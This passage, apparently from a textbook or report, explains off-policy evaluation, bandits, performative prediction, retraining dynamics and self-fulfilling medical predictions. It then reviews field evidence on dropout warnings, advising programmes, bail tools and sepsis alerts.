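A trial can also evaluate a decision rule that nobody has used yet. Suppose a rule prescribes reminders for some students and none for others. In a trial that used a fair coin, about half the students happened to get what the rule prescribes, and their average outcome estimates how well the rule would work. If the chances weren't equal, the analyst divides by them:

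estimated value of the rule = (1/n) × sum of Y / P(action received), over students who got what the rule prescribes

This is importance weighting again, applied to actions instead of features. In the 2018 student-aid trial, only 14% of students got no extra messages, so each of them would get a weight of about seven. The analyst also has to evaluate the rule on students whose data weren't used to choose it. The estimate then measures how well the rule would work on new students, as test error does for a predictor.

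In an ordinary trial, researchers treat everyone according to a fixed plan and draw their conclusions at the end, whereas a bandit algorithm updates its choices as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the algorithm resembles a gambler who must learn which of several machines pays best while playing them.

The algorithm observes only the result of the action it takes. Suppose 40% of students would file after a plain reminder and 50% after a friendlier one, but the college doesn't know this. It tries each reminder on ten students, and by bad luck four file after the plain one and only three after the friendlier one. If the college then always sends the reminder with the better record, it may keep sending the plain one forever, because it will collect no more data on the friendlier one.

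The simplest remedy is to choose at random for a small share of people, say 10%, and take the action that looks best for the rest. Even after the algorithm has learned that the friendly reminder works better, half of the random choices will still be plain reminders. That means 50 students in every 1,000 get the plain reminder, resulting in about five fewer applications. More refined methods explore less as evidence accumulates, although some exploration remains useful if people's responses may change. A contextual bandit also uses each person's features, so it can learn that different students need different reminders.

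Reinforcement learning extends this to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the situation that follows. Many methods estimate the value of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ × (highest value of Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A newspaper's discount may keep a subscriber this month but teach that person to wait for another one next year. An algorithm that counts only this month's renewals would miss the later loss. Kern and colleagues give the example of traffic lights that adjust their timing throughout the day. Because the system chooses each change by a known rule, its designers can often estimate the effects without worrying about hidden reasons for past choices.

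Kern and colleagues note that randomising is often impractical or unethical in high-stakes settings, so developers rely on past records and the assumptions those require. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that when the experiment and the treatment are paid for from the same budget, a larger experiment leaves fewer people to treat. In their model, if the loss from a poor ranking is inversely proportional to the experiment's size, each doubling costs twice as much as the previous one and brings half the improvement.

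Randomisation also doesn't make next year's cases resemble this year's. The New York reminders were nearly twice as effective in 2018 as in 2017, when the trial covered fewer colleges and had no texts that invited students to reply. Kern and colleagues hope that causal relationships will carry over to new settings better than correlations, but someone still has to work out which relationships stay the same.

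A trial can still measure a proxy for the outcome that matters. The New York trials counted applications filed by a deadline, although the university presumably cared more about whether students could afford to stay. Athey and colleagues cite some evidence that the two are connected: an earlier text-message programme that encouraged aid applications increased retention in the second year of college by 14%. The Criteo experiment counted website visits, which don't show whether the visitors bought anything. Proxies are a bigger problem for a bandit or a reinforcement learner than for a one-off trial, because the learner keeps changing its actions to increase whatever reward it has.

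The choice of reward also determines how much each mistake counts. An algorithm that gets one point for every application filed treats a student who would lose a few dollars without aid the same as one who would have to leave college. Its designers can give those students different weights, but they can't learn from experiments what the weights should be.

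## Predictions that change what they predict

If the nurse's calls work, patients whom the hospital's model correctly marked as heading for an expensive year will have a cheaper one, and the model will look wrong. A successful programme therefore makes the second half of the manager's fourth assumption false, because acting on the predictions does not leave them as reliable as before.

Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcomes or cases it is about. The result is a distribution shift caused by the model itself, unlike shifts from a flu season or an ageing population, which would happen without the model.

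### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and gamed predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome it forecasts more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a bank that charges some applicants a higher interest rate because its model predicts they are likely to default. The higher repayments then push some of them into default. Doctors can likewise make a predicted death more likely by withdrawing life-saving treatment from the patient.

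A self-defeating prediction makes its outcome less likely. If a navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert that the back road is fastest, the back road fills up and slows down. A hospital that follows up patients with a high predicted risk of readmission is trying to prevent the outcome it predicted.

Both kinds can mislead a developer who retrains the model on the new records. The follow-up calls keep patients out of hospital, so the retrained model learns that such patients are low-risk, and the hospital may stop calling them. When treatment is withdrawn, the retrained model learns that such patients nearly always die. The pneumonia records were misleading about asthma in the same way, but here the model itself prompted the change in treatment.

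People can also change their features to get a better score, which researchers call strategic classification. A patient who knows that high-risk people get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms. The standard model assumes that a person with features x weighs the benefit of each possible change against its cost:

x(θ) = the x′ that maximises f_θ(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f_θ(x′) is the benefit a person with features x′ gets from the model's decision, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing one's features from x to x′.

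Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a credit score of 600 or more. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $2 in fees and effort, so applicants between 550 and 599 will pay to reach exactly 600. If raising their scores doesn't make them more likely to repay, a score of 600 no longer indicates the same chance of repayment. The bank can again limit loans to applicants who started at 600 or above by raising the cutoff to 650, because no one else will find it worth the cost to reach that. But applicants who started between 600 and 649 must now spend up to $100 to qualify for a loan they could previously get without this expense, and those who don't know how to raise their scores get no loan.

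The cost to good applicants is called social burden. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) cites work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues on a bank that assumes every applicant is perfectly rational and fully informed. The rule that minimises the bank's prediction errors under that assumption imposes more social burden than the best rules under a broad range of other assumptions about applicants.

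Some changes people make in response to a model are real improvements. A loan applicant who pays off debts may become a safer borrower, whereas a family that buys books because a model uses them to predict school success hasn't necessarily helped its child. To tell improvement from gaming, the bank has to know which features affect repayment, not just which ones predict it.

People can also coordinate to influence what a model learns. In one strategy that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a group adds a rare signal, such as a hidden watermark in its videos, to training examples that carry the label it wants. Suppose the group supplies a share α of the data, and the signal would otherwise appear in a share ξ of cases. If the company fits the combined data as well as possible, the signal later produces the desired prediction with probability of at least

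1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

A group with 1% of the data and a signal found in one in 10,000 other cases would succeed at least 99% of the time.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, who was studying election forecasts. Published polls may draw voters to the candidate who is ahead or to the one who is behind.

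Let ŷ be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the share the candidate gets once voters have seen it. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The gap R(ŷ) − ŷ can't be negative at ŷ = 0, because no vote share is below 0, and it can't be positive at ŷ = 1, because no vote share is above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast never makes the result jump, the gap must be zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1. So at least one forecast will still be correct after voters have seen it. The proof doesn't show how to find that forecast or whether the outcome it predicts is desirable.

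### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and let D(θ) be the distribution of features and outcomes that arises once an institution uses that model. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the 2020 framework assumes only that the data change smoothly with the model, rather than deriving people's responses from their goals as strategic classification does.

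Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on cases from D. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model θ_S is one that retraining would leave unchanged:

θ_S = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

The developer compares all models on the same data, D(θ_S), in the stable case, but evaluates each model on the data its own deployment would produce in the optimal case.

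Many institutions simply retrain whenever the data have shifted. If θ_k is the model now in use, the next one is

θ_{k+1} = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_k))

Suppose a festival publishes a forecast θ of its attendance, in thousands. A higher forecast creates excitement and draws more people, so average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ. With squared loss, the best forecast for a set of records is their average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. If the first forecast is 0, the next are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and the gap to 20 halves each time. A forecast of 20 is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

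What happens in general depends on how strongly people respond:

| Average attendance | Forecasts after each retraining, starting from 0 | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| 10 − 0.5θ (some people avoid crowds) | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | 6.67 |
| 10 − θ | 10, 0, 10, 0, … | 5 |
| 10 + 1.5θ | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, … | None above zero |

In the third row, a correct forecast exists but retraining never reaches it. In the last row, every forecast attracts more people than it predicts, so the forecasts grow until a limit outside the formula, such as the size of the field, stops them.

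Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle down. It uses three numbers.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

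The strong convexity, γ, is the lowest rate at which the slope of the loss rises as the parameters change. A large γ gives the loss a sharp minimum, so the best model is well defined.

The smoothness, β, is the most that the same slope can change for each unit of change in a case's data.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and after k rounds

‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖

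For the festival's loss, (y − θ)², the slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y). This slope changes by 2 for each unit change in either θ or attendance y, so γ and β are both 2 and retraining converges if ε is below 1. In the first row of the table, ε is 0.5, and both the bound and the gap halve with every round.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three requirements fails. Neural networks normally fail one of them, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. Later work by Mehrnaz Mofakhami and colleagues covers more neural networks by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters. Similar results exist for generative models trained partly on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

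### Why stable models can be poor ones

If the spread of attendance around its average doesn't depend on the forecast, the festival's forecast of 20 is optimal as well as stable. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk, even when ε is below γ/β and retraining converges to it.

A small example reproduces the result. Suppose a video site recommends θ hours of documentaries a week, up to one hour. Viewers acquire the taste by watching, so their interest is z = 0.75θ. The site's profit is zθ − θ²/2, and the loss is the negative of the profit. Each time the developer retrains, they treat the current z as fixed and set θ = z, which maximizes profit for that z. Starting from one hour, recommendations fall to 0.75 hours, then 0.56, then 0.42, and continue toward zero.

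Because interest responds to exposure, the actual profit is 0.25θ². It falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and continues towards zero, even though each retraining makes the best choice for the data at hand. The condition for convergence holds, since γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.75. By the end, the records show viewers with no interest in documentaries, which seems to justify recommending none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

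An optimal model minimizes performative risk, but that may be a bad measure. Suppose a bank predicts the default risk of a group of borrowers and uses the prediction to set their interest rate. If it predicts 20%, it charges a moderate rate and 20% default. If it predicts 90%, it charges a ruinous rate and 90% default. Both predictions are accurate. When a correct prediction is p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first prediction and 0.09 for the second. The second prediction has lower performative risk because the borrowers' behaviour is easier to predict when nearly all of them default.

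Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts to separate these effects. If φ is the model in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well θ fits current conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket measures how much θ would lower its own error by changing those conditions, which they call steering. For borrowers who now default 20% of the time, a prediction of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.65. If acting on that prediction raises their default rate to 90%, the error falls by 0.56, to 0.09. Standard supervised learning has no term for this second effect, so it can't distinguish between a bank that predicts defaults accurately and one that causes them.

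Finding an optimal model is also harder than finding a stable one. A developer can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check for optimality, the developer needs to know what data every other model would produce. Using a model does provide some information about similar ones:

|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

Here θ is a model the institution has used, θ′ is one it hasn't, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a case's data. The institution can calculate Risk(θ′, D(θ)) from records it already has. If an untried model would be worse than the current one even with the most favourable shift the bound allows, the institution doesn't need to try it. But it needs a value for ε to use the bound.

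### Harmful models that pass their checks

After adopting a model, hospitals often monitor it by checking whether its AUC has held up. This can conceal harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients with a good chance of surviving six months. It trains a model to predict survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

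Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 70% survive | Treated, 70% survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40% survive | Not treated, 20% survive |
| Survivors among all 200 | 110 | 90 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

After the change, twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises because the centre has made survivors and patients who died more different, and so easier for the model to tell apart. Both periods have 9,900 possible pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. Before the change, the model ranked the survivor higher in 4,200 pairs and gave both patients the same score in 4,500. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 6,450/9,900, or 0.65. Afterwards, it ranked the survivor higher in 5,600 pairs and tied in 3,700, which gives 0.75.

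The formal result assumes, for simplicity, that patients fall into two groups in fixed proportions and that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one. Under the new rule, it treats only the group whose score is above a threshold. If the treatment helps both groups, or helps one and does nothing for the other, a rule that reserves it for patients with a good outlook can never lower the AUC. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the rule also harms the excluded group whenever treatment had been helping it. These results hold no matter how accurate the model was on the old records.

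Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group's results have moved closer to the other group's or further away. Whether that is good depends on what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
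| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes the outcome most hospitals want, which is fewer deaths among high-risk patients. Suppose 60% of a high-risk group and 30% of a low-risk group used to die, and a new treatment for the high-risk group lowers its death rate to 40%. With 100 patients in each group, deaths fall from 90 to 70, but the AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.55. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would lose this benefit.

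Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm, not as a substitute for proper evaluation. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and an AUC can change for reasons unrelated to the model. They recommend trials that give randomly selected clinicians access to the model and compare patients' outcomes. They note that the American and European regulatory guidance they reviewed on monitoring medical AI mostly concerns predictive performance.

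A calibration check would at least have flagged the model at the cancer centre, since it predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But the check would also have flagged the model if survival had doubled. If the centre then retrained the model, it would predict 20% survival and be calibrated again, and the lower figure would look like an even better reason to withhold treatment.

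Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, its use has not changed the distribution of outcomes. Suppose the model predicts 40% survival for a group. If it is calibrated on the old records, 40% of the group used to survive. If it is still calibrated afterwards, 40% survive now. So either the group's treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

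Their conclusion that such a model is no use for treatment decisions goes too far if the hospital cares about anything besides the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy had done nothing for the survival of patients with fast-growing tumours, the model would have stayed calibrated, and withholding radiotherapy would have spared them its side effects. It is safer to conclude that a model staying calibrated is no evidence that it has improved the outcome it predicts.

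*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this kind of harm could persist. Suppose a hospital stops offering ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. The model predicts a chance below that for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival gets worse. If the technology later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on such patients.

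The prediction can keep doctors from learning whether it was right, even if it causes no deaths. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When a patient dies because doctors withdrew treatment, the records look the same whether or not the patient would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and looking for patients who got treatment despite a poor prognosis. But as with the pneumonia patients who stayed out of intensive care, the records may not show why doctors chose to treat these patients.

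### Forecasts for each possible action

Some forecasting problems have no right answer in their usual form. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster announces the probability F of a surge in cases, and the government orders social distancing if F is above one-half. Distancing always prevents the surge, and without it a surge is certain.

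If the forecast F is above one-half, it triggers distancing and the true probability becomes 0. Otherwise there is no distancing and the true probability becomes 1, so no value of F is correct. The true probability jumps from 1 to 0 as F passes one-half, so the response isn't continuous and the 1954 argument doesn't apply.

The problem disappears if the forecaster predicts the outcome under each action:

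P(surge | no distancing) = 1

P(surge | distancing) = 0

The government reads both forecasts, orders distancing and avoids the surge, and both forecasts are right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures for several scenarios of future emissions, so a government that cuts emissions in response doesn't prove the panel wrong. An epidemic forecaster can also avoid the problem by predicting only the short period before any new policy could take effect, but such a forecast doesn't help the government choose the policy.

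The causal structure alone guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists only if two conditions hold. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. The first condition fails if a frightening forecast keeps people at home whatever the government decides. The second fails if the action and the outcome have an unrecorded common cause, the same problem that made the untreated pneumonia patients a poor guide.

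The bank could likewise predict default at each interest rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this could deal with defaults caused by high rates, but not with applicants who change their finances to get a better score. In that case, the applicants' response changes the features as well as the outcome.

Past records often can't supply conditional forecasts. One approach is to add the old model's prediction ŷ to the inputs and learn P(y | x, ŷ), the probability of the outcome given the features and that prediction. If the old model always gave the same prediction for the same features, no two people in the data have the same x but different predictions. The developer then can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features without further assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the effect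 can be identified in some settings, for example if the institution suitably randomised its predictions, and that the institution must at least have recorded them.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a reason to mislead. Suppose a surge has a 50% probability with distancing and 95% without, and the forecaster's pay depends on squared error. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the government chooses distancing, and the expected squared error is 0.25. A dishonest one reports 99% with distancing and 95% without, so the government decides against distancing and the expected squared error falls to 0.05. Nobody can test the false figure because the distancing never happens.

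Squared error is a strictly proper loss, which would ensure honest forecasts if forecasts didn't affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues show that when forecasts do affect outcomes, such scores generally no longer ensure honesty. When a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, they recommend paying the forecaster partly according to how well the decision turns out, plus a suitably scaled reward for accuracy. The forecaster then loses money by talking the government into a surge. But earlier work they cite shows that no score can generally guarantee correct forecasts for actions that nobody takes.

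### What researchers have measured

The theory depends on the response function D(θ), but there is very little evidence about its shape. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has mapped one by deploying a series of models and recording the data that resulted from each. Such a study would be expensive, sometimes unethical, and informative only about the models tested.

Most experiments instead take a fixed dataset, such as old loan records, and add a formula for how people respond. In a common version, the model is a weighted sum of features, and the penalty for changing a feature grows with the square of the change. Every applicant then moves the same distance in the direction that improves their score. If retraining converges, the experiment shows that the algorithm works when people respond according to the formula. The researchers choose ε, so the experiment can't show whether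 real responses are weak enough for the theorem to apply.

There are reasons to doubt the formulas. Banks keep their models private, so applicants can't respond to the exact parameters and probably react to a few simple facts about how the bank behaves. Applicants also take time to respond. Drivers may settle into new routes within hours of a change to a navigation app, but borrowers may need years to learn what a lender rewards, and the bank then has to wait to see who defaults. By then, the economy may have changed too.

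An institution that has used two models can compare the data from each, but this gives only a lower bound on ε, because people might react more strongly to some third model. The festival could learn the formula 10 + 0.5θ from two forecasts if it knew that the response was linear and that nothing else had affected attendance. Assuming a simple form can be worthwhile when data are scarce, even if the form is slightly wrong. More data will reduce the random error in the estimate, but not the error from choosing the wrong form.

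Researchers have had more success measuring the effect of a single change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on online search, using a browser extension that rearranged people's results. Consistently moving the top result down the page could change its traffic by as much as 66%. They then considered a hypothetical site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, they estimated that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The experiment is strong evidence that rankings change what people click on, but it didn't test what would happen if Google repeatedly retrained its ranking model on those clicks.

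Performative effects are more practical to study in schools than in banks, because a prediction doesn't change a student's past grades. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the few studies with real data come from settings like this, where predictions affect only the outcome. In one of these studies, Perdomo and colleagues examined a system that warns schools across Wisconsin which students may drop out. If the warnings work, some students should graduate because the system flagged them.

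## What deployed prediction systems have changed

A dropout warning can help a Wisconsin student only if someone at the school reads it and takes an effective action they would not otherwise have taken. The warning's accuracy on past students doesn't show whether any of this happens, so researchers have to study the system in use.

### From a score to an outcome

Raji and colleagues describe the steps between a prediction and its results as a chain:

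features X → risk score R → assessment Ŷ → decision D → outcome Y

The assessment is the category a score puts someone in, such as "high risk" for every score above a cutoff. The decision is what a counsellor, nurse or judge then does. An ordinary accuracy test compares the score R with the outcome Y and leaves out both the assessment and the decision. The framework also has a variable Z for the policy change, which covers whether the institution uses the tool, who sees the scores, and what staff may or must do about them.

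Raji and colleagues argue that a score can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. If the choice is between helping someone (1) and not helping (0), we can write this as a formula. Let D(1) be the decision staff would make with the tool and D(0) the decision they would make without it. As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's outcomes with and without help. The tool's effect on that person is then

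Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)) = [D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(1) − Y(0)]

The first bracket is zero if staff would have made the same decision without the score, however accurate it is, and the second is zero if the help doesn't work. If warnings lead a school to tutor 10 more students in every 100, and tutoring raises those students' chances of graduating by 20 percentage points, the graduation rate rises by 2 points. If it doesn't rise, the school needs to know whether counsellors ignored the warnings or the tutoring was useless, because a more accurate model would fix neither. The formula no longer holds if the label affects people directly, for example if a student gives up after learning that they have been predicted to fail.

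Comparing people the tool flagged with people it didn't flag won't measure its effect, because the flagged people were already at higher risk. An analyst can't compare flagged and unflagged people with identical features either, because the tool gives everyone with the same features the same score. Measuring the effect therefore requires something other than those features to vary.

| Design | What it can show | What can mislead |
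|---|---|---|
| Show staff the score in randomly chosen cases | The effect of seeing a score on decisions and outcomes | Staff may apply what they learn from the scores to the other cases |
| Give the tool to randomly chosen staff, wards or schools | The effect of working with the tool | With few units, chance differences between them matter |
| Compare people just above and just below a cutoff | The effect of the label on people near the cutoff | People further from the cutoff may respond differently |
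| Compare outcomes before and after adoption | The change in the whole institution | Other things may have changed at the same time |

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the cutoff design. Since 2012, Wisconsin has predicted the chance that each student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. For about 215,000 eighth-graders, the predictions had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and under 70% of the high-risk students.

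For most students, the state applies the high-risk label when the predicted chance of graduating is below about 75.5%. Students with predictions of 75.4% and 75.6% are practically alike, but counsellors see "high" for one and "moderate" for the other. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the lines there. They estimated that changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and that changing it from low to moderate raised the chance by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

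These results are compatible with a large effect as well as with none, though they are often described as finding no effect. A gain of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates also apply only to students near a cutoff, not to a student with a 30% chance of graduating, whom a counsellor might have worried about without any label.

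They also don't show which bracketed term in the formula was small. About two-thirds of districts regularly logged on to see the predictions, and the state recommended, but did not require, that schools start with high-risk students. The researchers had no records of the help that followed. Counsellors may have ignored the labels, helped moderate-risk students as much as high-risk ones, or offered help that didn't work.

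Perdomo and colleagues also cite two trials that randomly assigned whole schools to adopt early warning systems. In the larger one, run by the US Department of Education with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but the number of suspended students and the share with low grades did not change. Schools had trouble implementing the system, and a year was too short to measure graduation. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

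It is also unclear whether Wisconsin schools needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about a student's school and district predicted dropout nearly as well as the full model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by school and district alone would raise graduation at least as much as using individual predictions. But they assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. There is reason to doubt this, because the New York reminders did little for the students least likely to apply for aid.

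### Alerts and advisers at Georgia State

The best-known success for student warning systems comes from Georgia State University, which led a randomised trial at 11 large public universities. Participants were low-income students, first-generation college students, or both. Students in the treatment group got a dedicated adviser who combined computerised alerts with regular degree planning and prompt outreach. The others got their university's usual advising.

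Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023), in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, compared graduation rates in the treatment and control groups after six years. At Georgia State, in a sample of 964 students, 68% of the treatment group had graduated, against 61% of the control group. Across all 11 universities, with 10,037 students, the rate was 70% in both groups.

The Georgia State result, with a p-value of 0.018, could be luck. If the programme did nothing at any of the 11 universities, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least one would show a result that extreme. But there were reasons to expect a larger effect at Georgia State. It ran the programme for six years, while the other universities stopped after three, and many of them struggled to keep advisers or to deliver every part of the programme. The gain at Georgia State was also concentrated among Black students, who had received a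 relatively large amount of the advising; 70% of them graduated with the programme and 55% without it.

The 7 points are the effect of the whole package, and the alerts may have contributed little. Georgia State had already cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and in the treatment group it was about 150. To isolate the effect of the predictions, a trial would have to give both groups the same number of advisers and use alerts in only one group.

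In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) used logs of 5,269 meetings to examine what the advisers added. The researchers compared students who would look alike to an algorithm working from enrolment data, such as test scores and family finances. If advisers' actions were still related to how those students later did, the advisers might have known something the data lacked. About two-thirds of the actions belonged to types that showed this relationship. In their notes, advisers described one student who needed classes close together because of a health condition, and another who had been dropped for non-payment and had no books.

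The test can't prove that such actions helped. Students who ask for advice on next term's courses probably already intend to come back, so the advice would be linked to staying in college even if it made no difference. Schechtman and colleagues also had no record of the risk scores, so they couldn't measure how much the advisers relied on them. Still, the notes make it hard to believe that a university could get the same 7 points from the software without the advisers.

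### Judges and caseworkers with the final say

In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first results from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the tool's scores only in randomly chosen cases. In the preliminary data, the scores made little overall difference to judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool would have made them less accurate.

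A judge already has the defendant's criminal record, so a score based largely on that record may add little. Judges who see scores in half their cases may also learn how the tool works and apply the same reasoning to the other half, which would hide some of its effect. But a statewide law also had modest results. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson compared the periods before and after and found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they returned to their old habits over time.

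Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner reported in 2009 on a Swiss trial of software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare under each available employment programme and suggested the best one. The trial randomly assigned half of the caseworkers in the participating offices to get the software. They were free to ignore its suggestions and largely did. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the suggestions were any good, because caseworkers with the software made nearly the same choices as those without it.

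Overriding a prediction tool can make decisions worse or better. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. Schechtman and colleagues cite research on child-maltreatment hotlines, where call workers reduced racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. Forcing staff to comply stops both harmful and helpful overrides, so an institution should first find out which kind is more common.

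### Sepsis alerts

Hospital staff also ignore predictions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Alerts from other systems have changed what staff do, though it has been harder to show that they save lives.

*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of 1,377 patients with suspected sepsis who were at risk of missing the care recommended for the first three hours. An automated system paged clinicians about a random half of them. Clinicians delivered the recommended care to 22.7% of the patients they were paged about and 17.1% of the others. Mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without.

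The trial found no difference in deaths, but it was too small to rule one out. The pages changed care for about 5.6 patients in every 100. If full care lowered those patients' risk of death by 4 percentage points, overall mortality would fall by 0.056 × 4, or about 0.22 points. A trial would need roughly 245,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and this one had about 700. A trial in Thailand also measured how quickly patients were treated. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour when staff received machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care.

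Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested a sepsis alert in a trial large enough to measure deaths. They switched it on in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order, until every ward had it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, a reduction of about 15% after adjustment. The adjustment matters because each ward's period with the alert came after its period without it, so any other change over time could look like an effect of the alert. The alert used no machine learning, only a simple bedside score that counts signs such as fast breathing and low blood pressure, so even a crude prediction can evidently be useful if nurses and doctors respond to it.

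The better-known results for machine-learning sepsis alerts come from weaker designs. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, ran in five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. This compares quick responses with slow ones, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of having an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, notes that staff may respond faster when a patient is obviously infected or a shift is better staffed, and rates the study at serious risk of bias.

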